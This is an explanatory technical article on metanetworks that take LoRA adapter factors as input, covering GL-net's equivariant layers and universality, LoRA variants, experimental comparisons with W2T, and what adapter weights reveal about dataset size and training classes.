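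The shear G of the running example turns a row (x, y) of B into (x, x + y). Applying s after the shear gives (s(x), s(x + y)), while applying it before the shear gives (s(x), s(x) + s(y)). The two agree only if s(x + y) = s(x) + s(y). Refactoring with G = tI also requires s(tx) = t·s(x). Only multiplication by a constant meets both conditions, so s must be linear.

GL-net instead multiplies whole rows and columns by invariant numbers:

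- row i of B by s(sum of row i of BA)
- column j of A by s(sum of column j of BA)

The sums depend only on the product BA, so refactoring doesn't change them. Rescaling the rows of B multiplies B on the left by a diagonal matrix, which commutes with G just as Φ does. The sums also take little computation, because the network can get all the row sums by adding up the columns of A and multiplying B by the result, without forming BA.

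In the running example the row sums are 3, 2 and 0, and the column sums are 3 and 2. With the ReLU as s, the original and sheared factors become

```
original:   ( 3  0 )                 sheared:   ( 3  3 )
            ( 0  4 )   ( 9  0 )                 ( 0  4 )   ( 9 -2 )
            ( 0  0 )   ( 0  2 )                 ( 0  0 )   ( 0  2 )
```

The right-hand pair is the left-hand pair refactored by G, and both have the product

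```
( 27  0 )
(  0  8 )
(  0  0 )
```

Putterman and colleagues often use a simpler s, which is 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise, so it either keeps a row or sets it to zero. This naturally extends the ReLU, which also multiplies its input by 1 or 0 depending on its sign. The running example then passes through unchanged, while its negative, whose sums are −3 and −2, becomes zero.

A sum is a crude summary of a row. If a row of BA has entries 5 and −5.1, its sum is −0.1, so the step deletes the corresponding row of B even though the update acts strongly there. Training can compensate for this through the preceding linear layer, because Φ and Ψ determine what the sums measure.

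It is hard to say how well the nonlinearity works, because Putterman and colleagues often didn't use it. When they tuned the number of equivariant linear layers, they frequently found that one was enough, and the nonlinearity is only used between layers. They suggest that the nonlinearity may be more useful for tasks in which the output is itself an adapter.

### The output stage

The last equivariant layer produces a pair of small factors for each adapted matrix, about 32 by r and r by 32. The output stage multiplies each pair, which cancels G, then puts the entries of all the products in one list and feeds it to an ordinary network.

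With one linear layer, the product for each matrix is

(ΦB)(AΨᵀ) = Φ ΔW Ψᵀ

which is a 32 by 32 sketch of the update. It has 1,024 entries, while a 4096 by 4096 update has 16.8 million. Compressing and multiplying takes about 2.1 million multiplications, against 134 million for forming ΔW.

If ψ is a row of Ψ and φ is a row of Φ, both written as columns, the corresponding entry of the sketch is φᵀΔWψ. It measures how much of the update's output for the input direction ψ lies along the output direction φ. Training sets 32 input directions and 32 output directions for each matrix, and every adapter uses the same ones. The SVD uses different directions for each adapter, which is why ambiguous signs and tied singular values cause problems there. The sketch has neither problem, since small changes in the update always produce small changes in its entries.

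GL-net in this form is a restricted version of the network that takes the entries of ΔW as input. Each first-layer unit in the unrestricted network computes a weighted sum of those entries, using a 4096 by 4096 matrix of weights. In GL-net, each first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the entries of the sketch, using a 32 by 32 matrix C, which is equivalent to using the weights ΦᵀCΨ on ΔW. Every unit's weight matrix on ΔW therefore has rank at most 32 and is built from the same 32 directions on each side. For a first layer of 256 units and one adapted matrix, the unrestricted network has about 4.3 billion weights and GL-net has about half a million, including Φ and Ψ.

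GL-net and the network on ΔW are both exactly invariant, so if GL-net predicts better, the symmetry cannot be the reason. The advantage must come from having far fewer weights to fit or from easier training.

The compression can go much further, down to a single number for each adapted matrix. Putterman and colleagues did this to predict an adapter's CLIP score, a measure of how well a model's images match their prompts. They took the mean of each matrix product, which amounts to using one row in Φ and one in Ψ.

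### What the universality theorem covers

Putterman and colleagues prove that GL-net is universal, meaning it can approximate every continuous invariant function on a closed and bounded set of full-rank factor pairs. The ordinary network on ΔW in the last section can do the same.

The proof is short, because GL-net becomes exactly that network when Φ and Ψ are identity matrices.

The proof uses identity matrices for Φ and Ψ, so its GL-net does not compress the update. For a 4096 by 4096 update, Φ and Ψ each have 4096 rows, and the output stage receives all 16.8 million entries. The theorem does not cover the version people would train in practice, which has about 32 rows.

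A GL-net with one linear layer and 32 rows is not universal. A 32 by 4096 matrix Φ maps a space of at least 4064 dimensions to zero. If the eight columns of B are linearly independent vectors from that space, the sketch is zero whatever A is. Doubling the update leaves the sketch at zero, so the network gives the same output for both updates. It therefore cannot compute the Frobenius norm, an invariant function that doubles with the update. In the running example, with Φ = (1 0 0) and Ψ = (1 0), the sketch is the single number 3, and it would still be 3 if the update had 200 in place of 2.

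The theorem establishes that a network with equivariant layers and a product at the end can approximate any continuous invariant function, provided the layers are wide enough. This is a weak reason to prefer GL-net, since ordinary networks on raw or O-Aligned factors are universal in the same sense.

Whether 32 directions are enough depends on how the adapters differ, and has to be tested. Training can find the useful directions if the property of interest is encoded along a few that many adapters share, but a fixed sketch will miss much of the property if it is encoded along different directions in every adapter.

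### Other kinds of adapter

Some LoRA variants store more than two factors or combine them differently. For each variant, a metanetwork has to respect the changes to the stored factors that leave the weight update the same.

Two popular variants, PiSSA and LoRA+, keep the pair (B, A) and change only how training starts or proceeds, so Putterman and colleagues conclude that the same networks apply without modification. This is right about the symmetry, but the product BA has a different meaning in PiSSA. PiSSA starts from a nonzero pair (B₀, A₀), taken from the largest singular components of W, and subtracts B₀A₀ from the frozen matrix so that the model starts out unchanged. After training, the change from the original model is BA − B₀A₀, but a metanetwork that takes the stored factors as input gets only BA. Among PiSSA adapters of one rank for one base model, B₀A₀ is the same in every file,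 so a network can learn to allow for it. In a mixed collection, a PiSSA file and a plain LoRA file with equal products would represent different changes to the model.

Placing −B₀ next to B and A₀ below A solves this by converting the adapter to a plain LoRA pair of rank 2r, whose product is BA − B₀A₀. Li and colleagues prove that changing the starting point never raises the rank above 2r, and note that Hugging Face's fine-tuning library already includes the conversion. GL-net's layers accept the larger rank without modification.

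LoRA+ uses different learning rates for B and A. Li and colleagues show that it follows exactly the same path as plain LoRA with a larger scale α if B starts at zero and training uses an idealised form of Adam without weight decay or clipping. Under those conditions, any function of the final update gives the same output for LoRA+ as for plain LoRA with the larger α.

DoRA stores a magnitude for each column of W, along with B and A. The fine-tuned matrix is W + BA with each column rescaled so that its length equals the stored magnitude. The magnitudes are already invariant, because refactoring B and A changes neither W + BA nor the magnitudes. Changing a magnitude generally changes the model, however, and Putterman and colleagues propose adding the magnitudes to the list of numbers at GL-net's output stage.

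Kronecker adapters, such as KronA, build the update from two smaller matrices C and D by replacing each entry of C with that entry times D. Multiplying C by a nonzero number and dividing D by the same number leaves the update unchanged, and no other change to C and D does. A nonzero number is an invertible 1 by 1 matrix, so GL-net still applies if one flattens C into a column and D into a row and treats them as rank-1 factors.

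Some close relatives of the Kronecker adapter have more symmetry than scaling alone. *Diving into Kronecker Adapters* (2026) describes LoKr, which splits one of the two Kronecker components into low-rank factors and so adds a general linear symmetry at their inner rank. A sum of k Kronecker products with the same block sizes also has a general linear symmetry. Li and colleagues point out that, after a fixed rearrangement of its entries, such a sum is a matrix of rank at most k, which makes it a LoRA update in a different layout. Any matrix in GL(k) can therefore mix the k terms without changing the sum.

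The adapters in *SaMA* (2026) are products of block-diagonal matrices with fixed reorderings between them, and their only remaining symmetry is the rescaling of each coordinate. This symmetry group is smaller than the general linear group, so it permits more equivariant layers. A metanetwork for these adapters could therefore use separate weights for each coordinate.

For convolutional layers, which are common in image models, a low-rank adapter consists of two convolutions with no nonlinearity between them. The first reduces the input to r channels, and the second expands these to the output channels. One can therefore mix the r channels by any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the second convolution. Putterman and colleagues flatten every dimension except the r channels and then use the same linear layers. For example, if the first convolution has 320 input channels and 3 by 3 filters,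 A has r rows and 2,880 columns.

### Networks that output adapters

Equivariant layers would be more useful in a network that outputs another adapter. Such a network could take an adapter that generates images of a person and return one that generates the same person older, or it could remove an unwanted behavior from an adapter while keeping the rest. Equivariance would guarantee that the edited model does not depend on how the original adapter was factored.

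It would also limit what the edit can do. The edited factors have the same r as the input, so the edit cannot raise the rank of an update above r. It also cannot add anything to a weight matrix whose factors are both zero. Refactoring leaves a pair of zero factors unchanged, so it must leave the output unchanged too, and only zero factors have that property.

Merging two adapters by averaging their factors breaks the rule that separate pairs cannot mix. Averaging is a linear map that combines two pairs, each of which can be refactored independently, and this causes the failures described in the first section. Concatenating the pairs into a single pair of rank 2r avoids the problem but makes the file larger.

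In 2024, Putterman and colleagues left editing and merging to future work. The conference version, *GL Equivariant Metanetworks for Learning on Low Rank Weight Spaces* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2025), has a larger collection of adapters, but its abstract again lists only predictions. Nobody seems to have published a GL(r)-equivariant network that outputs adapters since then. Work on generating and editing adapters has used other methods.

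*Prompt2Effect* (2026) trains a network to write adapters for a model that turns images into video. It compares training on the raw factors with training on factors in a canonical form based on the SVD. The error in ΔW fell smoothly with canonical targets, but oscillated and ended substantially higher with raw ones. The likely cause is the same cancellation that occurs when factors are averaged, because a network trained to minimise squared error on the factors does best by predicting the mean of the correct answers.

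*Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, November 2026) did nothing to handle the symmetry. It trained a Transformer on about 5,700 adapters, each of which draws one synthetic face, to compress the raw factors into a code and reconstruct them. Moving the code in a fixed direction made a person gradually go bald while the rest of the face stayed the same. The same kind of edit worked about as well on the raw factors, but the code withstood random noise better. At a noise level of three quarters of each space's own spread, most of the noisy raw adapters drew textures instead of faces, while those decoded from a noisy code still drew recognisable people.

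These adapters have rank 1, so the only symmetries are rescaling and a sign flip, and they all come from a single training recipe. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well raw factors would work at rank 16. When Grävinghoff and colleagues added rank-2 adapters, they had to pad the rank-1 files to the same length. Reconstruction of the rank-1 adapters then became about a third worse by LPIPS, a measure of the visible difference between images.

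Outside adapters, networks that output weights are more common. *GradMetaNet* (2025) predicts how to change small networks that each store one image, so as to increase the image's contrast or thicken the strokes of a digit. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the adapter case because it deals with attention heads. The query and key matrices of a head affect its output only through their product, so they too have a general linear symmetry. The paper compares a metanetwork that respects this symmetry exactly, by multiplying the matrices, with one that respects only reorderings. The two were almost equally good at estimating which mixture of texts a small language model had been trained on.

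Another task was to identify each individual weight that fine-tuning had changed. Only the version limited to reorderings could do this, and it was right for 95% of the weights. The exact version could not, because it had already merged the weights into products. GL-net's layers avoid this problem by keeping B and A separate until the output stage, but Wolanowsky and colleagues also leave editing weights to future work.

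An editing network may not need strict equivariance. If someone refactors the input, the output has to stay in the same orbit, but it need not be refactored by the same G. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) calls this weaker condition quasi-equivariance. Its method refactors the output of an equivariant layer by a matrix that the network computes from its input. The matrix has the form I + ε·sin(M), where M is learned, the sine applies to each entry, and ε is small enough to keep the matrix invertible. When the method was used to predict the accuracy of small Transformers trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation with the true accuracy rose from 0.905 to 0.911, with 4.5% more parameters. The method was also tested on convolutional networks and networks that store images, but not on adapters.

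Adding this step to GL-net would not change its results. If the step turns (B, A) into (BH, H⁻¹A), every later layer passes H along and the output stage cancels it. If the network outputs an edited adapter, the product of the adapter's two matrices is the same with or without H.

The weaker condition matters for adapters because it allows a much simpler design. A network can put its input in canonical form, apply any layers and output any factors. Refactoring the input then leaves the output unchanged, and so in the same orbit. Such a network can raise the rank, combine different weight matrices and merge several adapters. The strict linear layers can do none of these. But the canonical form jumps near tied singular values, and so does the network, whereas GL-net's linear layers stay smooth there.

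## Does respecting the symmetry improve predictions?

An ordinary network that takes the raw factors as input can approximate any continuous invariant function, so universality gives no reason to expect it to predict worse than GL-net or W2T. Experiments in two papers have settled the question, at least for adapters trained for those experiments. For each paper, researchers trained thousands of adapters with known properties, held some out of the metanetworks' training, and measured how well each metanetwork predicted the properties of the held-out adapters.

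### The first comparison

Putterman and colleagues published the first large comparison in October 2024. They fine-tuned 3,900 rank-4 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, each on 21 photographs of one celebrity. Each adapter had its own random start, learning rate, number of steps, batch size and prompt. They also fine-tuned 2,000 rank-4 adapters for Qwen2 1.5B, a small language model, on science questions from the ARC test. They randomly varied the training settings for these adapters too, along with the sources of the questions.

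The metanetworks had four things to predict:

- the CLIP score of each image model, averaged over 33 fixed prompts such as "a clock tower"
- five yes-or-no attributes of the celebrity, chosen because their labels are the least noisy
- the validation loss of each language model, which measures its error on held-out questions
- the language model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC

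Four of the five designs were ordinary networks that differed only in their input. The fifth was GL-net.

| Design | CLIP score (error) | Attributes (accuracy) | Validation loss (R²) | ARC-Challenge accuracy (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | 0.988 | 72.4% | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Factors rotated to a template (O-Align) | 0.175 | 87.2% | 0.821 | 0.965 |
| Singular values only | 0.148 | 77.3% | 0.999 | 0.983 |
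| Full update ΔW | 0.169 | 89.1% | 0.987 | 0.981 |
| GL-net | 0.111 | 91.3% | 0.998 | 0.987 |

The error for CLIP scores is the mean squared error on normalised scores, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the average.

The network trained on raw factors came last on every task. On CLIP scores it memorised its training adapters, with an error of 0.047 on those and 0.988 on new ones. On celebrity attributes it could not fit even the training adapters. Its loss was almost the same on old and new adapters, and its accuracy did not vary from run to run, as one would expect if it always gave the more common answer for each attribute. If so, 72.4% is the baseline for that task, and the 77.3% from singular values is only 4.9 percentage points better.

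The raw network's CLIP predictions rank adapters slightly better than chance, although Putterman and colleagues describe them as no better than random guessing. Their description does hold for the size of the errors. For ranking, they report a Kendall's τ of 0.226. Kendall's τ is based on how often the prediction puts the better adapter first, across every pair of adapters. A value of 0.226 corresponds to the right order in about 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

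GL-net's lead looks smaller by the same measure. GL-net ordered about 85% of pairs correctly, and the other three designs ordered between 83% and 84% correctly. Someone who only wants to sort a folder of adapters by quality would hardly notice the difference between GL-net and a network given four singular values for each matrix.

When Putterman and colleagues generated images with the adapters that GL-net ranked highest and lowest, the difference in quality was plain to see. They presented the work at an ICLR workshop in 2025 and at the Learning on Graphs Conference that December, by which time the collection had grown to more than ten thousand adapters. Measuring a CLIP score the usual way takes 660 passes through the image model for each adapter, whereas a metanetwork needs one pass of its own. Putterman and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 50,000 times over standard evaluation,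 for both CLIP scores and ARC-Challenge accuracy. Somebody still has to train and evaluate the thousands of adapters from which the metanetwork learns, so the speed-up only matters to people with a great many adapters to assess.

### W2T against GL-net

In March 2026, Han and colleagues used larger collections of adapters and directly compared W2T, GL-net and three networks that take the raw factors as input: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN) and a Transformer designed for images (ViT). All their adapters have rank 8. They kept a tenth of each collection for testing and averaged the results over five runs.

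Three collections of adapters test whether a metanetwork can recognise what an adapter was trained on. The first has 10,177 Stable Diffusion adapters, one per celebrity, with 40 attributes to predict. The second, CUB, has 11,788 adapters, each trained on one photograph of a bird, with 312 attributes to predict, such as wing colour. The third, GoEmotions, has 20,000 adapters for the language model Llama 3.2 3B, each trained on one short text, and the metanetwork predicts which of 28 emotion labels the text has.

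A fourth collection of 10,000 Llama adapters tests the prediction of accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC.

| Network | Celebrities (AUROC) | Birds (AUROC) | Emotions (AUROC) | ARC-Easy, mean error | ARC-Easy, root mean squared error | ARC-Easy, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, raw factors | 51.6 | 47.8 | 49.4 | 1.29 | 3.31 | 0.72 |
| CNN, raw factors | 60.7 | 50.2 | 51.8 | 0.89 | 2.04 | 0.75 |
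| ViT, raw factors | 49.1 | 50.4 | 49.8 | 0.77 | 1.76 | 0.71 |
| GL-net | 89.5 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 0.43 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| W2T | 89.6 | 73.7 | 61.3 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

AUROC is the percent chance that the network scores an adapter with an attribute higher than one without it, so random guessing gives 50. The ARC-Easy errors are in percentage points of accuracy.

On attributes, the raw-factor networks score at or near chance, except for the CNN on celebrities. It scores 60.7, still far below the 89 or 90 of GL-net and W2T.

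Whether GL-net or W2T predicts better depends on the collection. On celebrities they are level. On birds W2T leads by about four points of AUROC, and by more on macro-F1 (18.3 against 10.7), which weights rare and common attributes equally. On emotions GL-net is at chance, and W2T is the only network with any real signal. That signal is weak, with a macro-F1 of 5.7 out of 100, which is too low to be useful for labeling adapters.

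Both methods are invariant, so the symmetry cannot explain a gap between them. On emotions, I would look first at the size of the updates, but neither paper reports much about them, so what follows is a reconstruction from the training recipe.

With a single training text, an epoch is one step. Han and colleagues trained for one to four epochs, with learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.0003. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each early step. B starts at zero, so its entries end up between a few millionths and about a thousandth, while A stays close to its random start.

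GL-net's sketch, ΦΔWΨᵀ, shrinks along with the update, so the output stage receives tiny numbers whose scale varies by a factor of up to 240 for reasons unrelated to emotion. W2T's canonical form splits each piece of the update into unit vectors and a singular value, so the direction vectors have length 1 however small the update is. Testing a GL-net that first divides each update by its norm, which would keep it invariant, would show whether scale is the problem.

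Tuning may also have affected the results. For the celebrity collection, Han and colleagues trained GL-net and the raw-factor networks with the same settings, while W2T had its own schedule, with a warm-up stage for some of its layers. Their GL-net had a single equivariant layer of width 64. They suggest that W2T's Transformer makes better use of extra examples. Their evidence is that its score rose more steeply than GL-net's as they increased the training data from 70% to 100% of the full set, which is a narrow range for judging a trend.

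The ARC-Easy results are more mixed than the attribute results. GL-net has a much lower mean error than the ViT on raw factors (0.43 against 0.77) but a higher root mean squared error (1.90 against 1.76). Squaring gives large errors more weight, so GL-net must usually be close but occasionally far off. W2T is ahead on every measure, and it improves on GL-net mostly by avoiding large errors.

### Finding adapters for the same task

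Han and colleagues also tested whether W2T's description of an adapter is useful for a purpose it was not trained for. They froze each network after training it to predict ARC-Easy accuracy, then used its internal vector for each adapter as a search key. The pool held 1,296 adapters, split almost equally among four tasks: ARC-Challenge, yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), school mathematics (GSM8K) and short Python programs (MBPP). Each query was an adapter trained on a handful of examples from one of these tasks, and the goal was to find adapters for the same task.

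The evaluation uses NDCG on the first ten results, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives more credit for correct results near the top. An untrained baseline ranks adapters by the cosine similarity of their raw weights.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | BoolQ | GSM8K | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of raw weights | 39.9 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 24.4 | 35.7 |
| MLP, raw factors | 35.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 75.7 | 27.8 |
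| CNN, raw factors | 17.6 | 42.8 | 4.8 | 33.0 | 24.5 |
| ViT, raw factors | 13.3 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| GL-net | 77.8 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 81.4 | 44.0 |
| W2T | 99.1 | 50.8 | 25.0 | 88.0 | 65.7 |

Each task makes up about a quarter of the pool, so a random ranking would score about 25. W2T scores far above that on three tasks. On GSM8K it scores at chance, while plain cosine similarity scores 33.4. Han and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between ARC-Easy and mathematics.

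The zeros need a different explanation. Random guessing would score 25, so GL-net's 0.0 on BoolQ means that it consistently matched BoolQ queries to adapters for other tasks. One possible reason is the length of training. BoolQ and GSM8K have thousands of training examples, while ARC-Challenge has about 1,100 and MBPP fewer than 400. The adapters in the pool were trained on full datasets, and the queries on at most 256 examples. A network that had mainly learned to measure the amount of training would match every query to the MBPP adapters, which had the least. The MLP's scores fit this pattern well. GL-net's fit it partly, since GL-net also separates ARC-Challenge from MBPP, which requires some information about the task.

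W2T's searches were also more accurate with more examples behind the query. The top result was for the right task in 38% of searches with one example, 63% with eight, and 71% with 256.

### How much of the gap comes from the symmetry

GL-net and W2T differ from a network on raw factors in many ways besides invariance, including size and structure. A fairer test would change only how the factors are written. The O-Align design of Putterman and colleagues comes close, because it differs from the raw design only by rotating the factors, which adds no information about the fine-tuned model.

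Respecting the symmetry improved predictions substantially. The error on CLIP scores fell from 0.988 to 0.175, accuracy on attributes rose from 72.4% to 87.2%, and R² for validation loss rose from 0.113 to 0.821. The raw network was expressive enough to do as well, but it could not learn from a few thousand examples which differences between factors to ignore.

O-Align removes rotations but not rescalings or shears. Using ΔW, which is invariant to all three, added a smaller improvement. The gain was about two percentage points on attributes, almost nothing on CLIP scores, and large only on validation loss, where O-Align's results varied widely between runs. This fits how adapters are produced, since random initializations differ mostly by something like a rotation, and nobody rescales the factors by large amounts before saving them.

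Han and colleagues ran a similar test in reverse, removing the QR and SVD steps from W2T and feeding it the flattened raw factors. On celebrity attributes, its scores fell almost to the level of the raw-factor networks. They fell much less when either of the two Transformer stages was removed. This is strong evidence that most of W2T's performance comes from the canonical form. But besides removing the symmetry, the canonical form pairs each output direction with its input direction, separates strength from direction and sorts the pieces by importance, and flattening the factors loses all of this at once. Making one token from each column of B and the matching row of A would have kept the pairing and isolated the effect of the symmetry better.

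The test with random refactorings confirms only that the network is invariant in practice. To judge whether invariance helps on adapters as people actually save them, we have to look at the accuracy figures.

A network could also learn the symmetry from data if one refactored each training adapter in many random ways and gave all the copies the same label, as is done with rotated photographs in image classification. Neither paper reports trying this on raw factors. It would be the natural alternative to compare with GL-net and W2T, although GL(r) is a large group to cover with examples, and each adapted matrix has its own copy of the group.

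### What an accuracy predictor may be measuring

In the first comparison, a network given only the singular values predicted validation loss with an R² of 0.999 and ARC-Challenge accuracy with an R² of 0.983. These scores are remarkably high, given that singular values measure how strongly an adapter changed each matrix but omit the directions of the change, and so don't show what the adapter had learned.

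The training recipe may explain this. Putterman and colleagues drew the learning rates for the Qwen2 adapters from a hundredfold range and also varied the batch size and number of epochs. A higher learning rate and more steps generally produce a larger update. All 2,000 adapters learned to answer the same kind of question, so their quality probably depended mainly on whether they were trained too much, too little or about right. The size of the update is a good guide to that. The same metanetworks were only modestly better than chance at predicting which question sources an adapter was trained on, which also suggests that they were not relying on what the adapter had learned.

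The ARC-Easy collection of Han and colleagues is an even clearer case. All 10,000 adapters were trained on the same full dataset. They differ only in learning rate (by a factor of up to 60), number of epochs, dropout and chance, so a metanetwork that predicts their accuracy is predicting the effect of the training recipe.

This would also explain why the raw-factor networks did so much better on ARC-Easy than on attributes. Rotating the factors does not change the total size of B, and A starts at a similar scale in every run. A network can therefore use the raw numbers to estimate how far training went, without handling the symmetry, if it has enough examples. On ARC-Easy, the ViT's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the true accuracies, close to GL-net's 0.93. The directions that encode a celebrity's face are much harder to find in raw factors, because they are mixed differently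 in every file.

CLIP scores are partly predictable from the size of the adapter weights. The learning rates for the celebrity adapters varied by a factor of 30, and singular values alone reduced the error to 0.148. GL-net's error was 0.111, a quarter lower, so its predictions drew on more than size, although it used only one number for each adapted matrix on this task.

The predictions can still be accurate and useful. Someone who downloads an adapter with no documentation doesn't know its learning rate, so a quick warning that it is overtrained would help. But the results do not show that a metanetwork can tell a good adapter from a bad one when both were trained with the same settings and one had better data. Testing that would require keeping the settings fixed and varying the quality of the data. A simpler check would be to predict accuracy from the learning rate and number of epochs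 alone, and compare the error with W2T's 0.32. Han and colleagues stored both settings with every adapter, but they don't report this baseline or one that uses only singular values.

Attribute prediction is a better test of the symmetry because the training recipe is unrelated to attributes such as whether a celebrity has a beard. A network therefore has to use the directions of the weight update to predict them, and the invariant methods do far better on this task.

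### When adapters share a starting point

The need for invariance and the difficulty of prediction both depend on how A is initialized. In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on several text-classification tasks and compared the resulting factors. The final A matrices were similar across tasks when the runs started from the same A, but dissimilar even on the same task when the runs started from different random A matrices. The B matrices were similar across repeated runs on one task and dissimilar across tasks.

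They also found that one can freeze A at random values and train only B with little loss in performance. If all adapters shared the same frozen, full-rank A, the symmetry would disappear, because B₁A = B₂A would imply B₁ = B₂. Each update would then have exactly one B, which a plain network could take as input without ambiguity. Training A from a shared initialization doesn't guarantee this, but the rank coordinates of different adapters should still roughly correspond as long as A changes little.

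A random start has a further effect that no amount of invariance can undo. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. After one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, starting from B = 0 and A = A₀, the update is

ΔW = −η g A₀ᵀA₀

Refactoring does not change this product, which still contains A₀. With r = 8 and n = 4096, the update responds to only 8 of 4,096 input directions, and a different random start gives a different 8. Two adapters trained on identical data can therefore have quite different updates. The random start affects the output directions less, because the columns of ΔW are always combinations of the columns of g. Zhu and colleagues measured similarity by canonical correlation, which compares the spaces spanned by two matrices and so ignores refactoring. The differences they found between A matrices are therefore differences between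 the updates themselves.

Putterman and colleagues gave every adapter its own random start, which is the hardest setting for raw factors. Nobody seems to have repeated their comparison on adapters with a shared start, so the evidence for that case is indirect and comes from successful work with raw factors on image generators. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) flattens each adapter's factors into one long vector and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Each adapter draws one person, and the resulting space is orderly enough to sample new people and edit existing ones.

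Grävinghoff and colleagues used adapters from the same collection and derived their baldness edit by fitting a linear model to the raw factors. Sign flips alone should ruin a linear method, even at rank 1. If half the adapters of bald people had the signs of B and A reversed, the average of their factors would be close to zero and have no meaningful direction. The edit worked, so the signs were probably consistent across adapters, as they would be if training always started from the same initialization.

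This collection's 64,974 adapters depict only 9,256 people, and Grävinghoff and colleagues split them by adapter, so the same person can be in both the training and the test set. They acknowledge that this makes their held-out scores optimistic. The celebrity collection of Han and colleagues avoids the problem because it has one adapter for each person.

*A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) uses fine-tuned weights to describe artistic style and accurately groups 3,360 adapters into 140 styles. It justifies comparing weights directly on the grounds that all the adapters start from the same pretrained model. A shared base model gives every adapter the same numbering of neurons, but only a shared A gives them the same rank coordinates. A laboratory that trains its own adapters can fix A in advance and may then do well with raw factors. Adapters on a public hub come from many people and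 random initialisations, and for those, both comparisons favour an invariant method.

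## What do adapter weights reveal about the training data?

People who publish an adapter often keep its training images or texts private. Researchers can still recover some facts about the data from the weights, such as whether a celebrity in the training photographs has a beard. They have also tried to work out how many examples there were, what they depicted and where they came from.

### How many images?

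Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, predict how many images were used to train a Stable Diffusion adapter. They first fine-tuned adapters on one to six images with all other settings fixed, and found that smaller sets produced larger weight updates. They attribute this to faster overfitting on fewer images. When the number of training steps is fixed, each image in a small set is used more often, and presumably moves the weights in much the same direction each time.

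For each adapted matrix in a new adapter, Salama and colleagues' predictor finds the training adapter with the most similar singular values at that position, and that adapter's dataset size gets one vote. The prediction is the size with the most votes across all 132 adapted layers. When they instead put all the singular values in one list and looked for a single nearest neighbour, accuracy on sets of up to 50 images fell from 86.1% to 48.6%.

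They trained the predictor on adapters for 15 subjects and tested it on adapters for 35 others.

| Possible numbers of images | Accuracy from the norm of each matrix | Accuracy from singular values | Mean error from singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 65.3% | 69.3% | 0.36 images |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 85.3% | 86.1% | 1.48 images |
| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1000 | 86.5% | 91.9% | 41.8 images |

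Accuracy is higher for the larger ranges because the options are further apart. Every test adapter had one of the listed sizes, so the predictor was never tested on an adapter trained on 25 or 700 images. Random guessing would be right 17 to 20% of the time.

The norm does almost as well as the full list of singular values, so most of the information is in the size of the update. This is a problem for adapters of unknown origin, because a higher learning rate also makes the update larger. Salama and colleagues found that using random seeds instead of one common seed lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, and that changing the batch size lowered it slightly more. A pool of adapters with widely different learning rates would be a harder test.

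The best version of the predictor uses the singular values of all the stored matrices, including those of B and A separately, which change when the factors are rescaled. A version that uses only the singular values of the product BA, which are invariant to this rescaling, reached 85.0%, only about one point lower.

### Counting images by adding up classes

Putterman and colleagues tested the same task on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten dissimilar classes. For each of the 1,023 nonempty combinations of classes, they trained two rank-32 adapters on one image per class. All 2,046 adapters had the same training settings but different random starts. Because each class contributes one image, the number of images equals the number of classes, and a metanetwork can be tested on predicting either this total or whether each class is present.

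The last column of the table is the accuracy one would expect from answering the ten yes-or-no questions and adding up the yeses.

| Design | Which classes (accuracy per class) | How many images (accuracy) | How many images, expected from adding up classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | 49.6% | 20.9% | 18% |
| O-Align | 87.8% | 35.2% | 40% |
| Singular values only | 65.6% | 73.1% | 21% |
| Full update ΔW | 88.9% | 31.6% | 42% |
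| GL-net | 90.4% | 46.8% | 46% |

GL-net is best at recognising the classes but far behind singular values at counting the images. Putterman and colleagues explain the gap with a short calculation. GL-net gets each class wrong with probability 0.096. Assume that its errors are independent, that half the classes are present, and that missing a class is as likely as adding one by mistake, so each has probability 0.048. The total is then right whenever the misses and the false alarms cancel:

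```
no errors                        0.904^10                   = 36.45%
one miss and one false alarm     90 × 0.048^2 × 0.904^8     =  9.25%
two misses and two false alarms  1260 × 0.048^4 × 0.904^6   =  0.37%
```

The factor 90 is the number of ways to choose one class to miss and another to add by mistake, and 1,260 is the number of ways to choose two of each. Cases with more errors add almost nothing, so the total is 46.1%. GL-net scored 46.8% when trained to count, and 43.5% when Putterman and colleagues trained it to recognise classes and added up its answers. They conclude that GL-net probably counts by recognising classes.

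That is plausible, but two methods can be equally accurate and still work differently. The networks trained on aligned factors and on ΔW also recognise classes well, yet their counts are much less accurate than the totals from adding up their class predictions would be. It would be more convincing if GL-net miscounted the same adapters under both kinds of training.

Adding up the class predictions of the network on singular values would give the right number of images for only about 21% of the adapters, compared with 24.6% for always guessing five. The network must therefore use something else, and the obvious candidate is the size of the update. Each run had 150 steps with one image per step, so a single image was used 150 times, while each image in a set of ten was used about 15 times.

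Counting images might explain most of this network's 65.6% accuracy on classes. Someone who knew only the number of images could answer "present" for every class when there are more than five images and "absent" for every class otherwise, and would be right 62% of the time on average. The network could therefore reach its accuracy even if the singular values contained very little information about which classes were present.

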